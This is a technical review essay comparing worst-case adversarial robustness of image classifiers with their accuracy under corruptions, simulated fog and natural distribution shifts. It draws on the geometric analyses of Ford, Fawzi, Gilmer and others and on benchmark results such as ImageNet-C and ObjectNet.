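# What worst-case adversarial robustness tells us about failures under natural distribution shift

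## Attacks, corruptions and natural shifts: what each test measures

Robustness is the degree to which a model keeps giving correct answers when its inputs differ from those in its training data. Most of the research is on image models, and it follows two lines. The first concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has altered slightly to make the model get them wrong. This became a field of its own from about 2014, and Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, remarked that "adversarial robustness" was often used interchangeably with "robustness". The second concerns changes that are not designed to fool the model, such as fog, blur, a new camera or a new country. Both lines of work report results as percentages, but whether a good result in one predicts a good result in the other depends on what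 each test measures.

A car's pedestrian detector is a neural network that marks the people in images from a forward camera. An engineer who wants to know how it handles unfamiliar inputs can choose from at least four tests.

The engineer can simulate an attack with a program that has full access to the network. The program computes a change of a few brightness levels per pixel, too small for a person to notice, that makes the detector miss someone at a crossing.

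Or the engineer can take clear photographs that already carry labels and add fog by computer. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, describe a pipeline of this kind. One network estimates the distance d of whatever each pixel shows, and an old optical formula, Koschmieder's law, then blends the clear pixel J with the colour A of the lit fog:

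I = J·t + A·(1 − t), where t = e^(−βd)

The share t of the original light that gets through the fog falls with distance, and the coefficient β sets the fog's density. As β increases, a pedestrian 100 metres away fades long before one at 10 metres.

Photographs of roads in real fog are harder to get. Fog is unpredictable, and, as Mohamed and Huang point out, it tends to keep people and vehicles off the streets, so each photograph contains fewer of them. A program that adds fog to clear photographs changes how the scene looks but doesn't reduce the number of people and vehicles in it.

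Finally, the engineer can drive the car to another city in good weather. Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2020) found in *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* that leading pedestrian detectors did well on the dataset their training images came from but poorly on others. A general-purpose object detector transferred better. *Pedestrian Detection* (2022) reports poor transfer even between two driving datasets that are very similar in camera position, image resolution and region.

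The four tests differ in which inputs they allow, whether the score depends on the worst input or the average, and what causes the change.

| Test | Inputs allowed | Score | Cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafted pixel change | Every image within a small distance of a test image | One error within that distance counts as a failure | An attacker who knows the model |
| Simulated fog | Test images after a fog program has run, at set densities | Average over images and densities | Software that imitates weather |
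| Real fog | Photographs from foggy roads | Average over photographs | Weather, and the traffic that changes with it |
| New city | Photographs from other streets | Average over photographs | Place, people, camera |

### The error set and two ways to measure it

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, supplied a notation that puts attacks and corruptions on a common footing. The error set E of a model is the set of all inputs on which its answer is wrong. Write p for the distribution of ordinary images, q for a distribution of corrupted ones, and d(x, E) for the distance from an image x to the nearest member of E. Then:

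- adversarial robustness = P[d(x, E) > ε], with x drawn from p;
- corruption robustness = P[x ∉ E], with x drawn from q.

Adversarial robustness is thus the share of ordinary images that have no error within distance ε, and corruption robustness is the probability of a correct answer on a corrupted image. Both depend on the error set E, but adversarial robustness depends on how close E comes to each image, while corruption robustness depends on how much of the corruption distribution q falls inside E. A very small region of errors within ε of an image makes that image fail the adversarial test but may hardly affect the corruption score.

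An image is a list of n numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, and a perturbation r is a list of n changes to those numbers. Norms measure the distance between the original and perturbed images. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of r, √(r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ²), and the ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest single change, max |rᵢ|. A perturbation is norm-bounded if its norm is at most a fixed limit ε.

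The two norms allow different changes. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, n is 3,072. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defences, sets the CIFAR-10 budgets at 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Shifting every value by 8/255 stays within the ℓ∞ budget, but the change has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Changing a single value by 0.5 is just within the ℓ2 budget but is about 16 times the ℓ∞ budget. A robustness figure therefore means very little without its norm and ε. The threat model consists of these two limits and the attacker's knowledge, which Croce and colleagues assume to be complete.

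Both definitions assume that the change leaves the correct label as it was, and Ford and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. It is nearly always true for a shift of 8/255, but for fog it holds only up to the density at which nobody can see the pedestrian.

Hendrycks and Dietterich draw the same contrast between average and worst case in slightly different notation. They define adversarial robustness as the model's lowest accuracy on the whole distribution under any small change δ. Read literally, this formula applies the same δ to every image. The version with d(x, E) is harsher because it uses the worst change for each image, which is what attack software computes.

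### Searching for the worst change, and training against it

Nobody can compute d(x, E) exactly for a large network, so testers search for perturbations instead. Croce and colleagues note that the exact problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two forms of the search. One looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. The other fixes ε and looks for the perturbation within that limit that most increases the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse and which training normally reduces.

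The standard method for a fixed ε is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the reference attack. In its ℓ∞ form it runs as follows:

1. Start at a random point within ε of the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, which gives the direction in which each value should move to raise the loss.
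3. Move every value one step of size α in that direction.
4. Pull back any value that now differs from the original by more than ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then check whether the model's answer is wrong.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained against an attack that takes seven steps of size 2, with ε set to 8 on a 0–255 brightness scale. Seven steps could change a pixel value by 14, but the attack limits the total change to 8.

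The best-known CIFAR-10 model from Madry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. The same model's accuracy was 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% against twenty steps, because the stronger attacks searched more effectively. An attack may fail because it is too weak, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues tighten this bound by running four different attacks in sequence, each on the images for which the earlier attacks failed. Proofs give a lower bound by establishing a certified radius, a distance from the image within which the model's prediction cannot change.

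Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues state its aim as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the model's parameters, y the correct label and L the loss. In practice, the training program takes a batch of images, runs PGD on each against the current model, and updates the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed versions. A classical result, Danskin's theorem, shows that such updates reduce the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the inner maximum is computed exactly. Neural networks meet neither condition, so the case for the procedure is that it works in experiments. Each update takes several more gradient computations than in ordinary training. The procedure also lowered accuracy on unaltered images, where the same architecture reached 95.2% with ordinary training.

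This objective trains the model on images within ε of clear photographs and does not include fog. Any effect adversarial training has on how the model handles other changes, good or bad, is a by-product.

### Corruption benchmarks

The most common test for changes not designed to fool a model is ImageNet-C, by Hendrycks and Dietterich. It corrupts the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with 15 algorithms. Three add noise, four add blur, four imitate weather or daylight (snow, frost, fog, brightness), and four produce digital or geometric effects such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Each has five severity levels, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the set. Researchers are not supposed to train their models on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how a model handles changes that are new to it.

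For each corruption, the score is the sum of a model's error rates over the five severities, divided by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. The average over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error. ResNet-50, a later and widely used network, scores 76.7%, so it makes roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet on corrupted images. On clean images it makes 55% as many (23.9% against 43.5%), so it loses part of its advantage over AlexNet when the images are corrupted.

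The definition of corruption robustness weights each corruption by its approximate frequency in the real world, but the mean corruption error weights all 15 equally. A delivery van in a foggy valley and a phone app that handles compressed pictures would need very different weights, and the mean corruption error is not a failure rate for either.

The benchmark simulates fog by laying a random cloud texture over each image, generated anew each time with the diamond-square algorithm from computer graphics. It does not use the optical formula above because ImageNet photographs come without distances, so near and far objects fade alike.

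### Natural-shift test sets

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes natural shifts from synthetic ones. A shift is natural if the test set contains only unmodified images, and synthetic if someone has modified existing images to test robustness. Four natural test sets for ImageNet models recur throughout the literature, and their makers built them in very different ways.

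In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built ImageNetV2, a set of 10,000 new images, by repeating the original collection process as closely as they could. They used the same photo site, a similar range of upload dates and the same instructions to annotators. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, though the ranking of the models hardly changed. When the researchers kept only the easiest images from their candidate pool, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level. A modest difference in how annotators select images can evidently cause a drop this large.

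*ObjectNet* deliberately varies background, rotation and viewpoint. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues had crowd workers photograph objects in their own homes with all three assigned at random, which removes the usual clues, such as a chair being upright, in a dining room and seen from the front. The dataset has 50,000 images in 313 classes, of which 113 overlap with ImageNet. On those 113 classes, performance dropped by 40 to 45%.

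Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues built ImageNet-A (*Natural Adversarial Examples*, 2019) by downloading photographs for 200 classes, removing every one that ResNet-50 classified correctly, and picking clear images by hand from the rest. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after filtering and 80 entered the final set of 7,500 images. Another network, DenseNet-121, scored about 2% on this set, against an estimated 90% for people. The 2% doesn't measure how often such photographs occur, because the filter removed the easy ones by design.

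ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, embroideries and other renditions, again in 200 classes. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected them because the original ImageNet instructions had excluded drawings and paintings. ResNet-50 misclassifies 7.9% of ordinary photographs in these classes and 63.9% of the renditions. The same researchers also built a test closer to the new-city case, using street-level photographs of shop fronts. Models trained on North American shop fronts made about twice as many errors on French ones, whichever form of data augmentation (training on artificially varied images) they used.

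ImageNet-A also shows that a test can be natural without being average-case, since its images are unmodified but were selected for being hard. Taori and colleagues include another such test, which uses video and scores a model on the worst frame among near-identical neighbours.

### Simulated weather is a synthetic shift

Researchers classify attacks, corruptions and natural shifts in different ways. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on standards under the EU's AI Act, describes a common division between adversarial robustness, which concerns intentional manipulation, and natural robustness, which covers noise and other disturbances that arise in deployment. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) uses three categories: distribution shifts, noisy or distorted inputs, and attacks. Simulated fog belongs with real fog if cases are divided by intent,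 since neither involves an attacker, but Taori and colleagues group it with adversarial examples because both are made by editing photographs with a program.

Synthetic corruptions predict performance under some real conditions much better than others. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, took models that label every pixel of a street scene and compared their scores on the 15 standard corruptions with their scores on photographs taken in real bad weather. The correlation between simulated and real conditions was 0.867 for snow but only 0.349 for fog, which accounts for about 12% of the variation between models. Simulated frost predicted scores in real fog better (0.680) than simulated fog did. The average over all corruptions correlated with real conditions at 0.759, and on that basis the paper calls synthetic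 corruptions a reliable proxy. That may be enough for ranking models in general, but it would be weak support for a claim about fog. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) likewise found that some selections of corruptions predict natural robustness much better than others.

A similar problem appears in training. Mohamed and Huang trained detectors on their simulated fog and then adapted them to real fog. At the default learning rate, what the detectors had learned from the simulation still hurt their performance on real images. A rate ten times higher reduced this harm and gave a small improvement over training on real fog alone.

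### Which inferences are sound

Some conclusions follow by definition, for any model, once the engineer knows the pedestrian detector's adversarial robustness for a given norm and ε. If no change within ε produces an error on an image, then no sensor noise, compression artefact or thin haze within ε does either. Adversarial robustness also cannot exceed ordinary accuracy, because an image that the model already gets wrong needs no change to produce an error. These conclusions require the true robustness or a proven lower bound; a failed attack is not enough. They also cover only changes within ε, which is usually 8 brightness levels, whereas fog that raises a dark coat's brightness from 40 to 140 changes it by 100.

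The definitions imply nothing about accuracy on images changed by more than ε. The evidence there comes from correlations across models, where those with higher adversarial robustness may also tend to do better in fog or in a new city. Such a correlation can depend on which models are compared, on the norm and on the shift. It can also come from ordinary accuracy, which may raise several scores at once. Effective robustness, defined as accuracy on shifted data beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts, is designed to remove this effect. Low adversarial robustness proves that errors lie close to many images, but it doesn't show how often a camera will record an image that causes one.

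The question is therefore which statements about a model's accuracy, P[x ∉ E], under simulated corruption, real weather or a new place must follow from its adversarial robustness, P[d(x, E) > ε], and which have only held for the models tested so far. This difference matters for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, because a correlation across earlier models may not extend to the one being deployed.

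## The geometric link between nearby errors and errors in random noise

Ford and colleagues make the strongest case for inferring one kind of robustness from the other. They argue that adversarial examples and errors on corrupted images are a single phenomenon. They begin with the simplest corruption, Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random number to each of an image's n values, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Image classifiers get some of these noisy images wrong, and a simple geometric model uses the error rate to predict how far the nearest error lies from the clean image. Attacks find errors at roughly that distance.

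### The half-space model

Suppose that a model is linear, so that a flat surface, its decision boundary, separates the inputs it gets right from the inputs it gets wrong. The error set E is then a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of the boundary. Let x₀ be a clean image that the model classifies correctly, d its distance from the boundary, and μ the error rate on noisy copies of x₀. The relation between d and μ takes four steps:

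1. A noisy copy is x₀ + σz, where z is a list of n independent standard normal numbers.
2. Only movement at right angles to the boundary brings a copy closer to it. If w is the vector of length 1 in that direction, the copy is an error exactly when σ(w·z) > d.
3. Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, so w·z is itself one standard normal number, whatever w and n are.
4. Therefore μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below t. Solving for the distance gives d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

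If noise with σ = 0.1 produces an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is at distance −σΦ⁻¹(0.01) = 0.23 from x₀. This distance doesn't depend on the number of pixel values n, but the typical distance from x₀ to a noisy copy does, because it is σ√n. That is 0.17 for an image with three values and 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072. The CIFAR-10 figure is about 24 times the distance to the nearest error. Random noise is spread over all 3,072 directions, only one of which leads straight to the boundary, while an attack can put the whole change into that one.

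Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, had already studied the same geometry in the opposite direction, using the distance to the nearest boundary to work out how far one must go in a random direction to cross it. For a linear model with n input dimensions, this is about √n times as far. They also considered an intermediate case, in which an attacker can search for the worst change but only within a random subspace of m dimensions. The factor is then √(n/m), so an attacker confined to a hundredth of the dimensions needs a change only ten times as large as the smallest unrestricted one, which may still be invisible on a large photograph.

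### How closely trained networks follow the formula

Neural networks do not have flat decision boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the formula holds for them. For each test image, they found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. According to the formula, that error should be 2.33σ from the image. They tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks trained either normally or on noisy images, and one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Most of the results were close to the predicted distance.

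The adversarially trained network deviated most from this relationship, with its nearest errors farther away than its performance in noise would suggest. On average, training on noise and adversarial training both increased the tolerable σ and the distance to the nearest error. Training on noise increased the tolerable σ more, while adversarial training increased the distance more. The plotted points are medians over groups of 50 images, so the fit describes typical images, and individual images may deviate from it.

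One such exception is a photograph of a panda. At σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of its noisy copies "miniature poodle", from which the formula predicts that the nearest poodle error is at a distance of 0.246. An attack targeting the poodle class found an error at 0.189, but an attack that could target any wrong class found an "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. The rate of poodle errors in noise therefore gave a fair estimate of the distance to the nearest poodle error, but a poor estimate of the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

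Fawzi and colleagues had also found a close fit. For four networks on MNIST (small images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they divided the measured distance to an error within a random subspace by the distance that √(n/m) predicts. The average ratio stayed between 1.00 and 1.10 as the subspace shrank to a hundredth of the input dimensions. On ImageNet, that still leaves the attacker well over a thousand dimensions to search, so these measurements do not reach the case of purely random noise.

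### What the isoperimetric inequality proves

The fit to the line is an observation about particular networks. Ford and colleagues add a theorem that holds for any model, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. It belongs to the same family as the old result that, of all flat shapes with a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. For Gaussian noise the half-space takes the circle's place: of all sets that contain a fraction μ of the noisy images, it has the fewest noisy images close by. For any error set E, and for x a random noisy copy of x₀,

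P[d(x, E) ≤ ε] ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ).

Now let ε be the median distance from a noisy image to its nearest error. The left side is then one half, and since Φ⁻¹(½) = 0, the inequality becomes

median distance ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

The right side is the half-space formula again, but here it is an upper limit and requires no assumption about the boundary. If a model gets 1% of noisy images wrong at σ = 0.1, at least half of all noisy images lie within 0.23 of an error. Ford and colleagues estimated the median distance to an error for five networks, using 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, and found that it was already close to the limit. Such networks cannot become much more robust around noisy images unless they also make fewer errors in noise.

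At σ = 0.6, a model would need an error rate in noise below 10⁻¹⁵ to raise the median distance to the nearest error to 5. Training on noisy images leaves the error rate far above that. A CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained and tested at σ = 0.15 correctly classified 99.9% of its noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

However, the theorem is about noisy images, while an adversarial test starts from the clean one. In high dimensions noisy copies almost never land near the clean image, so the error rate on those copies alone puts no useful limit on how far the clean image is from an error. For example, a model could be right on every image within 5.71 of x₀ and wrong on everything beyond. At σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy CIFAR-10 copies would fall outside that radius, and the median noisy copy would be only about 0.16 from an error, as the theorem requires. But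 the clean image would be 5.71 from its nearest error, roughly 25 times as far as the half-space formula gives. No real network is likely to look like this, but the theorem doesn't rule it out. Using the noisy error rate to estimate how far a clean image is from an error therefore depends on the boundary being roughly flat, which has to be measured.

### Adversarial Spheres

Researchers can bound the distance from the clean inputs themselves to the nearest error when the inputs have a simple enough distribution. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), widely cited as *Adversarial Spheres*, introduced a task with such a distribution. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the model must identify which sphere the point is on.

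They trained a network on 50 million points and found no errors on 20 million test points. An attack that moved only along the surface of the sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart. Test error can therefore be too small to measure while most inputs have an error close by.

The explanation is again isoperimetric. If a model misclassifies a fraction μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of the order of Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n. Errors are farthest from the rest of the sphere when they form a cap, the part that a flat cut removes. In high dimensions nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so even a cap with 1% of the surface is near most points. With n = 500 and μ = 1%, the estimate is about 0.10. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks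 of three designs, and all came close to this limit while their error rates were large enough to measure. Moving errors substantially farther away on this task would therefore require far fewer of them.

Photographs and handwritten digits are not spread evenly over a sphere. Gilmer and colleagues showed how much this matters with a hypothetical error set for MNIST, a half-space placed across the direction in which the digits vary most and containing 1% of them. The average distance from a digit to this set was 6.59, compared with 1.3 to the errors of an ordinary trained network with 0.7% error. Test error on MNIST therefore doesn't force errors to be as close as they are, and training can move them away without first reducing test error. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly concludes that the sphere result is a warning about geometry and probably does not explain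 practical adversarial examples by itself.

### From a safe neighbourhood to safety in noise

The inference so far has been from errors in noise to nearby errors. An engineer with an adversarial robustness figure needs the converse, from no nearby errors to few errors in noise. If the error set is a half-space and no error lies within ε of the clean image, then μ ≤ Φ(−ε/σ). With ε = 0.5, the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10, and σ = 0.1, the model would misclassify fewer than one in three million noisy copies of the image.

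This treats all errors as lying behind one boundary, but a CIFAR-10 model has nine wrong classes for each image. The simplification matters little, because giving each wrong class its own half-space multiplies the bound by at most nine.

The argument depends on the assumption of flatness. A ball of radius 0.5 around the clean image contains practically none of the noisy images, which lie about 5.54 away. Without flatness, a model that was wrong on everything more than 1 away from the clean image would pass the adversarial test and fail on essentially every noisy copy.

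Even a gently curved boundary can greatly change the error rate in noise. Suppose the boundary in the earlier example, 0.23 from the clean image, curves like a sphere of radius 66. At the distance of the noisy images, it departs from a flat surface by 5.54²/(2 × 66), which is also about 0.23. The error rate in noise rises from 1% to about 50% if the boundary curves towards the clean image, and falls to about two in a million if it curves away. On a plot of a two-dimensional slice, this curve would look almost straight.

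Fawzi and colleagues' theorem for nonlinear models explicitly assumes that the boundaries are nearly flat. Every radius of curvature, on each boundary that matters, must be at least 5n/m times the distance from the image to that boundary, and a further constant makes the requirement stricter. For a single random direction in CIFAR-10's space, the radius must be more than 15,000 times the distance. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a boundary that bends towards the image in some directions and away from it in others may behave like a flat one on average. Fawzi and colleagues judged the curvature from two-dimensional slices because it was too difficult to estimate numerically. In those slices, the boundaries looked nearly flat except where those of several classes met.

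Slices are weak evidence, though, because each shows only two directions out of thousands. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues reproduce slices near a single image in which the boundary ranges from flat to highly curved, depending on the directions chosen. Ford and colleagues present some slices that resemble a half-space and others that do not. One of these slices passes through a clean image and two errors from random noise, and its boundary never comes close to the clean image.

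### The MNIST exception

One of the models that Ford and colleagues tested shows the converse failing. Mądry and colleagues had trained it adversarially on MNIST, and it resisted small perturbations much better than an ordinary model. In most kinds of noise it did worse:

| Test images | Ordinary model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
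| Pepper noise, which overwrites random pixels | 81.4% | 27.5% |
| Noise in the 100 directions in which digits vary most | 63.3% | 47.1% |
| Random small shifts in pixel positions | 89.5% | 93.2% |

The probable cause is that nearly every pixel in MNIST images is close to pure black or pure white, so a network can learn a threshold, treating all dark values as black and all light values as white. This removes any change too small to carry a pixel across the threshold. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 carries some pixels across, and pepper noise overwrites them outright. As a change grows, the model therefore doesn't respond at first but later responds strongly, unlike a model with a flat boundary. Ford and colleagues attribute the exception to this violation of their linearity assumption.

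Photographs have many intermediate shades, so the same trick would destroy much of their content. That is a reason to treat MNIST as a special case, but other datasets may still have shortcuts of their own. An engineer who relied only on the adversarial figure would have chosen the worse of these two models for a scanner that produces noisy images.

### Noise as a check on false defences

Even where the link is only approximate, it can help check whether a defence works. Some defences make the gradient that PGD relies on useless without moving the errors any farther from typical images. PGD then fails, and the defence appears to work until someone tries a different attack. Measuring errors in random noise doesn't require a gradient. If a defence has really moved the boundary away from typical images, and the boundary is roughly flat, the model should also make fewer errors in noise.

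Ford and colleagues applied this check to several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken. Some compressed the image or reduced its number of brightness levels, and others removed noise, moved pixels around or resized the image at random. None of the defences improved accuracy on images with Gaussian noise. This test takes far less work than a thorough attack, and it would have given the inventors good reason to suspect their defences.

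The check can still mislead in both directions. The MNIST model would fail it, although its resistance to small perturbations was real. A model trained on Gaussian noise would pass easily, even though its robustness to attacks improved only moderately. If a defence shows no benefit in noise, it is worth testing with a stronger attack before accepting or rejecting it.

### Recent measurements of the boundary

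In 2016 the boundary's curvature could not be estimated numerically. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured it directly for networks trained on CIFAR-10. For each of 100 test images, they searched for the direction in which the boundary is closest, then for the closest direction at right angles to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, and the boundary usually stayed close in the directions between them. Errors near an image therefore fill large continuous regions rather than isolated spots that noise would never hit, which agrees with the half-space picture.

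Paiton and colleagues' curvature results, from 50 of the images, are more mixed. At every boundary point they examined, the boundary bends towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. It bends much more strongly in the directions that attacks use than in random ones. Since noise moves an image mostly in random directions, this helps to explain why the flat model predicts errors in noise well even though the boundary is curved in attack directions. In ordinarily trained networks, the boundary near clean images bent away from the image on average, which would make errors in noise somewhat rarer than the flat model predicts from the distance to the nearest error.

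Adversarial training flattened the boundary, especially close to the test images. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) likewise reports that a normalised measure of curvature improved by more than three orders of magnitude, both with adversarial training and with a method that penalises large gradients. So the converse may be safer to assume for robustly trained networks than for ordinary ones. But Paiton and colleagues measured curvature at the boundary points nearest to images, and as the sphere of radius 66 shows, a small average curvature has large effects at the distance of the noisy images.

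Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, tested the half-space model at short range. For each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, they took a successful attack and 100 random changes of the same length, then gradually turned each random change towards the attack. If the local boundary is flat, accuracy should stay high at first, then drop abruptly once the change points far enough towards the boundary. Most images showed this pattern, but accuracy fell more gradually for a minority that were so close to the boundary that random changes alone often caused errors. Because every change was only as long as a small attack, the experiment supports flatness near the image but doesn't test it at the distance of heavy noise.

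A rival account emphasizes the overall extent of each class more than the nearest boundary. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) sampled images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. Most of these images look like noise to a person. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network they varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while natural images of one class varied in about ten. A region that spans almost all the dimensions passes close to every image, which would explain why a small change can move an image into any class. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had class regions of lower dimension, down to about 250.

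A half-space also extends in all 3,072 dimensions, so the figure for ordinary networks is compatible with a flat boundary. The figure for the most robust networks is harder to reconcile with a flat boundary and suggests that their class regions are not shaped like half-spaces far from natural images. Some of the decline may come from the 90% confidence threshold. As Salvatore and colleagues note, robust networks are typically only 60 to 70% confident in test images they classify correctly, so the threshold excludes much of what these networks recognise.

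### Changes with a preferred direction

Even if the boundary were perfectly flat, the distance to it would not generally predict errors in weather. The half-space formula assumes that noise has the same spread in every direction, but fog lightens neighbouring pixels together and lowers contrast across the scene. A change of length 5.54 crosses a flat boundary 0.23 away when the cosine of the angle between the change and the direction w is above 0.042. Random noise in 3,072 dimensions exceeds this value one time in 100. A structured change of the same length could exceed it on nearly every image or on none, depending on what the network has learned. Training that moves the boundary away along some directions can also bring it closer along others. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Ford and colleagues did very well in noise but was worse than an ordinary network in simulated fog.

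## Robustness to corruptions and simulated weather

Ford and colleagues tested the same networks on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C. Adversarial training raised their average accuracy across the corruptions from 76.3% to 80.9%. But as the poor result in fog suggests, accuracy rose a great deal on some corruptions and fell sharply on others. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five severity levels.

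| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training on Gaussian noise (σ up to 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise (grain, as in dim light) | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% | 71.6% |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| Snow | 83.3% | 82.6% | 87.3% |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% | 91.8% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
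| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |

Adversarial training helped with every kind of noise. It also brought gains of 29 points for glass blur, 7 for Gaussian blur and 3 for zoom blur, but small losses for motion and defocus blur.

The adversarially trained network is about 8 points less accurate than an ordinary one on unaltered images, which explains some of its losses on corrupted ones. Its deficit on brightness is 7 points, so brighter images did it no extra harm. On contrast, the gap at the mildest level is 8 points (94.7% against 86.7%), which its lower accuracy on unaltered images explains, but at the most severe level it is 30 points (85.7% against 55.3%). The gap in fog also grows from 8 points to 32. The network trained on noise did even worse at the most severe contrast level, scoring 19.4% on a task where guessing gives 10%.

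Ford and colleagues had no publicly available ImageNet model with enough adversarial robustness to test, so their ImageNet results cover only training on noise. This training raised accuracy on images with Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5%, but lowered it on images with fog from 60.0% to 54.0% and on images with reduced contrast from 45.2% to 39.0%.

These ImageNet figures come from corruptions that the researchers applied in memory. The public ImageNet-C files contain the same corruptions after JPEG compression. On those files, the accuracy gain under noise shrank to less than 4 points (36.6% to 40.3%), and the loss in fog nearly disappeared, with both networks at about 52%. At the strongest noise level, the noise-trained network scored 57% in memory and 10% on the files, although a person can hardly see the difference between the two versions. Anyone comparing published corruption scores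 needs to know which version each one used.

### The frequency account

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) proposed a reason why the same training helps with noise and hurts in fog. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, each with its own frequency. Low frequencies make up broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies make up fine detail such as grain and sharp edges. In photographs, most of the variation is at low frequencies.

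Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, but photographs are much weaker at the high frequencies that carry fine detail, so the noise affects fine detail much more. Many kinds of blur also remove or change fine detail, while fog and reduced contrast mainly alter broad patterns. Yin and colleagues suggested that training on noise or on attacks teaches a network to ignore fine detail and rely more on broad patterns, which makes it more sensitive to anything that disturbs those patterns.

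This requires that a network can classify images from either source, and Yin and colleagues showed that it can by training and testing ImageNet models on heavily filtered images. The models were right more than 30% of the time on images reduced to blobs of colour, and about 50% of the time on images reduced to fine patterns that are almost invisible to people.

To find out which frequencies a network is sensitive to, Yin and colleagues made a Fourier heat map:

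1. Choose a frequency (i, j), which fixes how many waves fit across the image and how many fit down it.
2. Build a pattern U that contains only this frequency and has an ℓ2 norm of 1.
3. Multiply U by a fixed length v and a random sign, and add the result to each colour channel of a test image. For CIFAR-10, the researchers set the length to 4.
4. Do this for many test images (1,000 for CIFAR-10) and record the network's error rate.
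5. Repeat for every frequency, and plot the error rates on a grid with the lowest frequencies at the centre.

All the perturbations have the same length, so differences across the grid reflect frequency alone. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network made many errors everywhere except at the very centre. The adversarially trained and noise-trained networks made far fewer errors at high frequencies, but their low-error region at the centre was smaller. Yin and colleagues found the same pattern with random noise. The ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the other two when the noise was filtered to leave only the lowest frequencies, but far more with high-frequency noise.

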